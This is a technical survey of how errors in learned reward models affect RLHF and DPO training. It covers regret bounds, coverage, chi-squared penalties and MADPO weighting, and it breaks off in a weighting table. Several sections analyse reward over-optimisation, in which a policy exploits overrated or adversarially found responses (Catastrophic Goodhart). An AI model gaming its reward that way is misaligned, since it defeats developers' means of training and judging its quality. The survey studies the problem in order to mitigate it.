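# Robustness of preference-based fine-tuning to errors in learned reward models

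## How a learned reward model is used in preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks in which quality is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, such as summarising a long post or replying tactfully to a complaint. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many such choices make up a dataset of comparisons. Training then usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, and then use its scores to train the language model. Because the scores are estimates, any errors in them affect the second stage in ways that depend on how that stage uses the scores.

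The classic recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), OpenAI tuned a model on about 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Recent recipes have many more stages, and much of the effort now goes into problems whose answers a program can check. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists. For instance, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 model combined rewards from such checks with rewards from learned reward models.

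### From comparisons to scores

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

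To fit a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, r̂(x, y). They then adjust the network to minimise the average, over the dataset, of

−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that fitting the reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert's book advises a single pass through the data, because the model soon starts to memorise it.

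The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to that prompt changes no predicted probability. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward, and a score of 4 on one prompt does not indicate a better response than a score of 2 on another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual training objective, so this kind of reward error is mostly harmless. It can do harm in rejection sampling, a practice Lambert describes in which developers generate several responses per prompt and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. If they select the highest scores across all prompts, responses to a prompt with inflated scores crowd out the rest. Because the absolute level of the scores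 is arbitrary, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour of the model trained with it, rather than by its raw scores.

### The penalised objective and its solution

A language model under training is, in mathematical terms, a policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a fixed reference policy π₀, normally the same model after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The standard objective is to find the π that maximises

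(average of r̂(x, y) over the policy's own responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π₀) over responses drawn from π. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π₀, so a smaller β allows more optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

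This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the problem into one of minimising the average of log(π / π₀) − r̂ / β. Now define a new distribution,

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(r̂ / β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. With q in hand, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore q: the reference probability times exp(reward / beta), normalised.

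Because of the exponential, the effect of a reward error depends strongly on beta. Suppose two responses have equal reference probability and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. This error multiplies that response's odds relative to the other by 2.7 at a beta of 0.5 and by 148 at a beta of 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used both beta values in their experiments, though the effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the rewards.

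The formula is an idealisation. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress that it assumes a policy class containing every possible distribution, whereas a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. The formula also describes the endpoint of optimisation, which a finite training run may never reach.

### Direct preference optimisation

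Rafailov and colleagues obtained a simpler method by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible texts. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of q gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

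−log σ(β · h), with h = log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)).

The implicit margin h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it still estimates a reward, given by β · log(π / π₀). Each gradient step weights a pair by σ(−β · h), so the pairs that this reward currently ranks wrongly get the most weight.

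Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, give a reason to bring back a separate reward model despite DPO's simplicity. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy flexible enough to fit each response separately. The DPO loss then keeps falling as h grows, and the implicit margin goes to infinity. A larger beta slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Developers can regularise a separate reward model so that its scores stay finite, and then use those scores to constrain the policy.

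### Four uses of the scores

In the second stage, a reward model can provide a score to maximise, label new pairs, set a target for the implicit margin, or weight each pair's loss. To compare these uses, suppose response A has a true reward of 1.0 and response B has a true reward of 0.8, with equal reference probabilities. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B 1.3, so the estimated margin in A's favour is −0.3 instead of 0.2.

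**A score to maximise.** In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely, subject to the KL penalty. Errors in the scores change the training objective. With a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy would produce A about seven times as often as B, but the policy that is optimal for the learned scores produces B about twenty times as often as A. Because the policy keeps generating new text, it can also find overrated responses unlike any that annotators compared. The result can be over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

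Best-of-n sampling maximises the same score without training the policy. It draws n responses from the model and returns the one that scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, which keeps the KL divergence from that model below log n. For n = 128, where Rafailov and colleagues saw the gains level off in a dialogue task, this limit is about 4.9 nats.

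A reward model can serve as a **labeller**, comparing fresh responses in place of a human, and a method such as DPO then trains on the resulting pairs. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset this way from 120,000 prompts, sampling several responses to each and taking the highest-scoring one as chosen and a random one as rejected. To compare training algorithms cleanly, the paper treated its reward model as the true judge, which made the labels correct by definition. In ordinary use some labels are wrong, and the example pair would enter the data as a win for B. Because a label shows only which response won and not by how much, a scoring error affects it only by reversing the pair's order, and an error just large enough to do so is as damaging as a much larger one. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses also favours those that the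 reward model overrates. Some variants relabel during training to keep the pairs up to date with the policy; Lambert cites Discriminator-Guided DPO as one.

Fisch and colleagues use the reward margin as a target value. They train the policy so that its scaled implicit margin, β · h, matches the reward margin, with the squared difference between the two as the loss. The method needs no human label on the pair, and developers can compute all the scores once, in advance. Sun and colleagues treat this as one of a family of losses that measure the distance between the policy's margin and some target. Ordinary DPO corresponds to an infinite target. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant designed to curb overfitting, sets the target at one half for every pair. In the example, the target would be −0.3 instead of 0.2, and an exact fit would pass the whole error of 0.5 to the policy, shifting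 the log-odds of the two responses by 0.5 / β. Maximising the penalised score would produce the same shift. Fisch and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solution over a sufficiently diverse set of pairs. On a limited set, the reward model's errors on responses outside the set do not directly affect the policy.

The reward model can also set how much each pair counts, leaving the human label unchanged. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by a factor that strengthens the signal from close pairs and weakens it for obvious ones. If the reward model is wrong, training still pushes towards the response the annotator preferred, but too strongly or too weakly. This seems to be the mildest of the four effects, although when annotators disagree about the same two responses, unequal weights on the opposing labels also shift the balance the policy reaches between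 those responses.

### Where reward errors come from

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one or a few labels. Suppose 75% of people would prefer one answer to another, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a true margin of 1.1. Three annotators will all choose that answer 42% of the time, and with only one annotator there can be no disagreement. An infinite margin fits unanimous labels best, as Rho notes, so a flexible model with little data tends to exaggerate the margin.

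Preference labels are noisy. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, two raters agreed 65% of the time on pairs from two well-performing systems and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement on close pairs, and more labels will average it out, but they won't remove a bias that the judges share. AI judges, which now supply many of the labels in public datasets, are known to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Extra labels from the same judge only make the reward model reproduce those preferences more exactly.

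A reward model can be wrong because its model class cannot fit real preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. Real preferences often break these assumptions, and then no setting of the reward model is right. More data may not help. Gopalan and colleagues give an example for the implicit reward in DPO, with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1 and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. When most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, training on unlimited clean data makes the policy favour the first response over the better second one, and average true reward drops below its starting point. This outcome depends on the mix of pairs in the data, which would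 not matter if the model class could represent the true reward.

A reward model learns from responses that some earlier model wrote, so its scores on other kinds of text are extrapolations. Coverage is how well the comparison data represent what the policy produces. It tends to worsen as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

### Average, ranking and worst-case error

Average error is the typical size of the mistake in reward margins over a set of pairs, usually pairs like those in the comparison data. Ranking error is the share of pairs the reward model puts in the wrong order. Worst-case error is the largest mistake on any response a policy could produce, whether or not the data contain anything like it.

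A reward model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it doubles every true difference in reward, it ranks responses perfectly but has a large average error. This does not harm best-of-n or labelling, but reinforcement learning behaves as though beta had been halved. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to preserve the correct order of responses. That is enough for best-of-n, but not for the penalised objective, whose solution also depends on the size of the differences. Conversely, a model whose scores are all nearly correct may misorder a large share of close pairs, though these errors reduce true reward only slightly.

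The gap between average and worst-case error is the more dangerous one. For example, every sensible response to a prompt might have a true reward of 0, while one nonsense response has a true reward of −1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. The reward model scores everything correctly except the nonsense, which it scores as 2. Its average error on the reference policy's responses is three millionths, and no held-out test of ordinary size would find the fault. Yet at a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy for these scores produces the nonsense more than 99% of the time. At a beta of 0.5, it does so less than once in ten thousand responses, and best-of-128 would return it about once in 8,000. An actual reinforcement learning run might never sample the nonsense, and so never learn to produce it, which is one reason worst-case guarantees can look much more pessimistic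 than experimental results.

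## Proofs about policies that maximise a learned reward

A short proof shows that if a reward model is never wrong by more than a small amount, the policy that maximises its scores cannot be much worse than the ideal one. For real reward models, there is only evidence of accuracy on average, which gives much weaker protection, as the example of the nonsense response showed. Most of the theory concerns which extra conditions or changes to the training objective can make up for this weaker protection.

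### When every error is small

Fix one prompt, and write d(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the reward error on response y. Suppose that d(y) lies between −e and e for every possible response. Let π\* be the policy that maximises the penalised objective with the true reward, and π̂ the policy that maximises it with the learned reward. Both have the closed form derived earlier: the reference probability times exp(reward / β), divided by a normalising sum. Call the two sums Z and Ẑ. Dividing one policy by the other cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

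log(π̂(y) / π\*(y)) = d(y) / β − log(Ẑ / Z).

The term d(y) / β lies between −e/β and e/β. So does log(Ẑ / Z), because Ẑ / Z is the average of exp(d / β) over responses from π\*, and every value in that average lies between exp(−e/β) and exp(e/β). The log-ratio of the two policies therefore lies between −2e/β and 2e/β. If e and β are both 0.5, a response's probability can differ from its probability under π\* by at most a factor of 7.4 in either direction. With the same e and a β of 0.1, the limit is a factor of 22,000.

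The loss in the objective needs a separate argument. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity with the learned reward. For any single policy the KL terms are identical, so J and Ĵ differ by at most e. Hence

J(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π\*) + e ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e ≤ J(π̂) + 2e.

The middle step holds because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Training on the learned reward therefore lowers the true objective by at most 2e relative to π\*, whatever the value of beta. The argument does not use the closed form, so it also covers a restricted class of policies, provided π\* is the best policy in that class. If training stops short of the maximum of Ĵ, the bound grows by the shortfall.

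When errors are small compared with β, the loss is even smaller. It equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) exactly. An error between −e and e has a variance of at most e², so the loss is at most e² / (2β). With an error of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05 instead of 0.2.

These limits apply to the penalised objective, but the true reward alone can fall much further. Suppose that beta is 1 and that one excellent response has a true reward of 10 and a reference probability of exp(−10), while all other responses have a reward of 0. The ideal policy gives the excellent response a probability of 50%, for an average true reward of 5. If the reward model underrates that response by 1 and overrates all others by 1, the trained policy gives it a probability of only 12%, and the average true reward drops to 1.2. The penalised objective falls by only 0.33, because the trained policy stays much closer to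 the reference policy. The 2e bound therefore offers little reassurance here to someone who cares about the quality of the answers and regards the penalty only as a safeguard.

No one can evaluate the bound for a real model either, because e is a maximum over all possible texts, and people have judged almost none of them.

### Average error and coverage

To see where average error falls short, it helps to split the loss, or regret, into two parts. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π\*) and Ĵ(π̂), and using again that π̂ maximises Ĵ, gives

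J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (average of r − r̂ over π\*) + (average of r̂ − r over π̂).

The KL terms cancel, leaving the amount by which the reward model underrates the ideal policy's responses plus the amount by which it overrates the trained policy's responses. The overrating is usually the greater worry, because training selects π̂ for scoring highly under the reward model.

A test on held-out comparisons measures neither quantity. It measures error on responses from whatever model produced the data, which for simplicity we can take to be the reference policy. Let M be the mean squared error on those responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any policy π,

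average of |r̂ − r| over π ≤ √(C(π) · M), where C(π) is the average of π(y) / π₀(y) over π's own responses.

The coefficient C(π) measures coverage. It equals 1 when π is the reference policy and becomes large when π favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so a high value means poor coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this coefficient and a similar inequality, with errors in reward margins instead of raw scores, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward. Combined with the split, the inequality limits the regret to √M times the sum of √C(π\*) and √C(π̂). The problem fixes the ideal policy's coverage, but the trained policy's coverage depends on the result of training, and an unlucky reward model can lead training to almost any policy.

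Consider a prompt for which every response has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them all correctly except one, which has a reference probability of 0.0001 and gets a score of 10. The mean squared error is 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, which looks excellent. In 1,000 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, there is an 82% chance that the faulty one never appears. The closed form gives the probability of this response under the trained policy, and from it the two divergences:

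| Beta | Probability of the overrated response | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 69% | 5.7 | 2,365 |
| 0.5 | more than 99.99% | 9.2 | 4,999 |

The table uses Huang and colleagues' convention for the chi-squared divergence, (C(π̂) − 1) / 2. Many textbooks leave out the factor of one half. Without it, the middle value would be about 4,730.

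Halving beta from 2 to 1 changes the overrated response from a rare output to the policy's usual one. The KL divergence changes much less than the chi-squared divergence because it averages the logarithm of π / π₀, whereas the chi-squared divergence depends on the coverage coefficient, which averages the ratio itself. At a beta of 1, the ratio for the overrated response is about 6,900, and its logarithm is 8.8. A policy that produced only this response would have a KL divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, so at a beta of 1 the greatest possible penalty is smaller than the 10 points of reward available.

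The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tight in this case. At a beta of 1, it limits the average overrating on the trained policy's responses to √(4,730 × 0.01) = 6.9, and the actual average is 0.69 × 10 = 6.9. No true reward is lost, since all the responses are equally good, but the policy has moved 5.7 nats from the reference policy without gaining any. If the overrated response had a true reward of −3 and still scored 10, the average true reward would fall to about −2.1.

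### Pessimism under partial coverage

Comparisons are unlikely to reveal an error in the reward given to a rare response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) showed that the standard method of fitting a reward model can produce such errors even when its assumptions are correct, however much data there is. In the paper's setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The features could be the internal state of a frozen language model, with only the last layer left to learn. The policy is greedy, meaning it returns the response with the highest score, and there is no KL penalty.

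Their counterexample has four responses and, in effect, two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Response A has both features, B has only the one with weight −1, C has neither, and D has only the one with weight 0.1. The true rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so D is the best. Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C.

Repeatedly comparing A with B gives an increasingly precise estimate of the weight of 0.1 but no information about the weight of −1, because both responses have the harmful feature. The only evidence about that weight is the single choice between B and C. With probability 27% the judge prefers B, and maximum likelihood then gives the harmful feature a positive weight. In that case the learned reward is highest for A or B, so the policy loses at least 1 in true reward. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1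 however large n becomes.

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the worst weights that still fit the data acceptably, rather than by the single best estimate. For a linear reward, this means subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated reward, and the penalty is larger when the comparisons provide little information about the features involved. In the example, the penalty on A and B does not shrink as n grows, since both depend on the weight that only one comparison tested, while the penalty on D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Consistent with the theory, in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as data accumulated and the plain policy's did not.

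In general, with d features and n comparisons, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times √(d/n), times a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's features, plus a small term for the chance that the bound fails. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the penalty lowers the scores of other policies that rely on poorly tested features.

A developer could compute the penalty for a frozen network with a linear last layer, but not the regret bound, which depends on an unspecified constant and the coverage of an unknown best policy. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the permitted range of rewards. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the whole network is trainable. They suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy plays a similar role, and regard their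 analysis as a rationale for it. The rare-response example shows how imperfect a substitute the KL version of that penalty can be. Other researchers have tried to build pessimism into the loss function.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty, one based on the coverage coefficient. Suppose that π̂ maximises the average learned reward minus β · C(π), and compare it with any other policy π\*. The same split as before gives

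true reward lost ≤ √(C(π\*) · M) + β · C(π\*) + [√(C(π̂) · M) − β · C(π̂)].

Only the terms in square brackets depend on the trained policy. As C(π̂) grows, the square root grows more slowly than the penalty, so the bracket is at most M / (4β), and the bound no longer depends on the trained policy's coverage. Choosing β to balance the remaining terms gives a loss of at most 2√(C(π\*) · M). In the rare-response example, M is 0.01 and the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so a β of 0.05 guarantees that training loses no more than 0.2 of true reward relative to the reference policy. A KL penalty cannot give this guarantee, because it may be little more than the logarithm of the coefficient whose effect it would have to cancel.

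Most of the paper concerns a version without a separate reward model, called χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. It changes one line of DPO. Where DPO compares the logarithms of z = π / π₀ for the chosen and rejected responses, χPO compares z + log z:

−log σ(β · φ(z of chosen) − β · φ(z of rejected)), with φ(z) = z + log z.

It also clips the difference to a fixed range. The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm to a KL penalty of the same strength. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because their derivation requires the optimal policy to give every response some probability, which this penalty ensures. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For the overrated response above, the combined penalty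 gives a probability of about 0.09% at a β of 1, compared with 69% under the KL penalty alone. At a β of 0.1, the combined penalty still gives only about 1%.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the exact optimum of the regularised problem. Rewards must be bounded, and so must the differences in implicit reward that the policy class can express. With a suitable beta, the regret against any chosen policy π\* is then at most of order

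V · exp(2R) · √(C(π\*) · log|Π| / n),

where V is the limit on implicit reward differences and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. As with Zhu and colleagues' result, only the coverage of π\* matters.

The formula shows how the need for data grows, but it doesn't give a useful numerical guarantee, because the required number of comparisons grows with the square of exp(2R), and exp(2R) is already about 22,000 when R is 5. The best beta depends on the coverage of π\*, and Huang and colleagues say it's unclear how to choose beta from data. A beta proportional to 1/√n works without knowing the coverage, but the bound then grows with C(π\*) instead of its square root.

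They also analyse the two-stage pipeline directly, with a smoothed chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty. Smoothing keeps the penalty finite when a policy is very far from the reference. The guarantee has the same form, but with the size of the reward model class in place of |Π| and without the factor V. It also has an extra term for the limited number of prompts, which need no labels, and another for incomplete optimisation.

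To show that the KL penalty is at fault, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO performs poorly at every value of beta. The reference policy gives a decent, safe answer half the time. Two other responses, one excellent and one worthless, are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither. Two candidate reward functions that disagree about which is which then fit the data equally well, and the proof assumes that DPO picks the wrong one. If beta is below 1 / (2 log n), the policy favours the worthless response far too much. If beta is above that value, the policy stays too close to the reference to use what the data do show. In the worst case, DPO's regret shrinks only as fast as 1 / log n, while χPO's shrinks as fast as 1/√n. At a million comparisons, ignoring constants, these are 0.07 and 0.001. The construction is contrived, and breaking the tie in the worst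 possible way makes it harsher, but it rules out a general guarantee for DPO like χPO's.

Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with those in the dataset. At a beta of 0.05, a normal setting, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons after one pass through the data, about the same as DPO's 55.8%. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At a beta of 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. However, for numerical stability, they replaced the function in the theorem with a variant that has two extra parameters, which they tuned for χPO and which DPO doesn't have. The results support the claim that a stronger penalty makes training less sensitive to a poor choice of beta, but they give little reason to expect a better policy when beta is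 already well chosen.

### Errors with heavy tails

The results so far assume that errors are bounded or at least have a finite mean square. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what a KL penalty can achieve when very large errors are not especially rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

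How far a policy can raise the learned reward while staying close to the reference policy depends on the tail of the reward's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a value above t falls as t increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually exceeds exp(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's responses and has a finite mean, then there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

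The construction moves a small probability, c/t, onto responses that score above t, which raises the average score by about c or more. For example, suppose that c is 10 and the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces responses above the threshold 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it produces them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by more than 10 in both cases. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the same construction would require close to 10 nats at any high threshold.

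If the true reward is light-tailed, a nearly unchanged policy also has a nearly unchanged true reward. So when errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some nearly unchanged policies get enormous learned rewards with no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The closed form for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalising sum is infinite at every beta and the penalised objective has no maximum.

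A more favourable theorem applies when the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average true reward then grows without bound as beta falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast, under somewhat stronger conditions, when they select responses whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does when n is large. As the threshold rises, the selected responses keep improving if the error is light-tailed, but end up no better than average if it is heavy-tailed.

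To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Because random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses, but was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence, whereas the exploit in the theorem requires very little divergence.

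This is decent evidence about two small reward models. Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores and inferred the distribution of errors from it, and their search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. No model with a finite context window can have a truly heavy-tailed reward, since the number of possible inputs is finite, so in practice it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Anyone with access to a reward model can repeat the test, but the theorems don't provide a way to calculate a numerical limit on the loss from its result.

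Experiments have found over-optimisation, which the favourable theorem would seem to rule out if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because the theorem's independence assumption fails, since whatever earns a response an undeserved score may also make it worse. They construct a case in which light tails do not guarantee that true reward keeps rising, even though the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly right, except that it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Almost all of the very highest scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive noise, and raising the score threshold further never brings the average true reward of the selected responses much above 1.

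Bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, with the outcome depending on the details of training. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some implementations do. In these runs, the policy can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other responses declines.

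They leave open whether another penalty would cope better with heavy tails. The coverage inequality partly answers this, since it holds for any error with a finite mean square, including heavy-tailed ones. In the numerical example above, moving 1% of the probability onto responses with a reference probability of one in a billion gives a coverage coefficient of about 100,000. At the higher threshold, the coefficient is about 100 million. As the threshold rises, the chi-squared penalty for this kind of shift keeps growing, while the KL penalty becomes negligible.

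### Bounding the reward error from data

All these results start from the reward error or some assumption about it. A bound on the error calculated from the comparisons themselves would be more useful. Zhu and colleagues derived one for linear rewards, up to a constant. Their bound for nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, has an extra term that comes from the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish even with infinite data. They left open the problem of removing it.

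Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove that term under additional conditions in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They bound the distance between the learned and true parameters by a quantity proportional to √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. They also assume a limit on how fast the score can change with the parameters, so a small distance implies a small error on every response. Essentially the same 2e argument then bounds the loss of the resulting policy, with no KL penalty.

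The bound holds only under demanding conditions. Some setting of the network must reproduce the true reward exactly, the reward function must have bounded derivatives up to third order, the parameters must lie within a limited range, and the dataset must be large enough. Most importantly, the comparisons must constrain every parameter. To check this, one takes the gradient of the reward margin for each pair, computes its outer product with itself, and averages the resulting matrices over the dataset. The smallest eigenvalue of this average, α, measures how well the data determine the least certain direction in parameter space. If α is zero, the bound guarantees nothing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

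For a reward model built from a language model, α will be zero. Each comparison constrains one direction in parameter space, so 100,000 comparisons can constrain at most 100,000 directions, and the network may have billions of parameters. More data would not necessarily help. In a standard attention layer, for example, doubling one set of weights and halving another leaves every output unchanged, so no comparison could distinguish the two settings. Because many parameter settings give the same scores, distance between parameters is a poor measure of reward error in such networks, and an α of zero doesn't imply that the scores are wrong.

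Chen and colleagues also give a version of the bound that replaces the unknown true parameters with the learned ones, so α can in principle be computed. They say their result is also tighter than Zhu and colleagues' for linear rewards, but their comparison keeps a regularisation constant fixed as the amount of data, n, grows. Zhu and colleagues had already recommended shrinking that constant in proportion to 1/n, which makes their bound go to zero as well.

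In small problems, the analysis can guide the choice of what to compare next. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with a known reward function and a reward model of 84 parameters. They started from 100 comparisons, more than the number of parameters, so α could be positive. The initial reward model ordered 73.4% of pairs correctly. Adding fifty samples chosen at random raised this to 77.4%, while adding fifty chosen to increase α raised it to 96.4%. A policy trained on the improved reward model also came closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward.

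## Proofs about preference losses weighted by a learned reward

If a reward model only sets how much each human label counts, as in Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO), training never searches for responses with high scores. Rho proves that replacing the ideal reward model with an estimated one changes MADPO's training loss by a limited amount, a property called plug-in stability. This does not by itself limit the change in the trained policy, because a small change in a loss can go with a large change in the policy that minimises it.

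### How MADPO sets its weights

DPO uses the same beta for every preference pair. Rho argues that this makes the policy overfit obvious preferences and learn too little from subtle ones. MADPO therefore fits an ordinary reward model, freezes it, and uses its margins to weight each pair's DPO loss.

Let ŝ be the reward margin of a pair, which is positive when the reward model agrees with the annotator and negative when it disagrees. MADPO first computes a coefficient from the size of this margin:

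c(|ŝ|) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + A · exp(λ(|ŝ| − τ))), with A = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min).

Here c_max is above 1 and c_min is at least 0 but below 1. The coefficient is close to c_max for close pairs, equals 1 when the margin reaches the threshold τ, and falls towards c_min beyond it. The parameter λ controls how abrupt the change is. The weight and the loss are then

w(ŝ) = σ(c(|ŝ|) · ŝ) / σ(ŝ) if ŝ > −τ, and w(ŝ) = 1 otherwise;

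loss = −w(ŝ) · log σ(β · h),

where h is the implicit margin, as before. The denominator σ(ŝ) is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and the numerator is the probability it would give if the margin were c times as large. The weights are meant to make the policy learn as if close preferences were stronger than they are and obvious ones weaker.

The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, as in one of Rho's tests, and illustrative values of c_min = 0.5 and λ = 1.

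| Size of margin | Coefficient c | Weight if the reward model agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees | The same without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.97 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3.95 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 1.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 6.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.995 | 1 | 111 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 22,000 |

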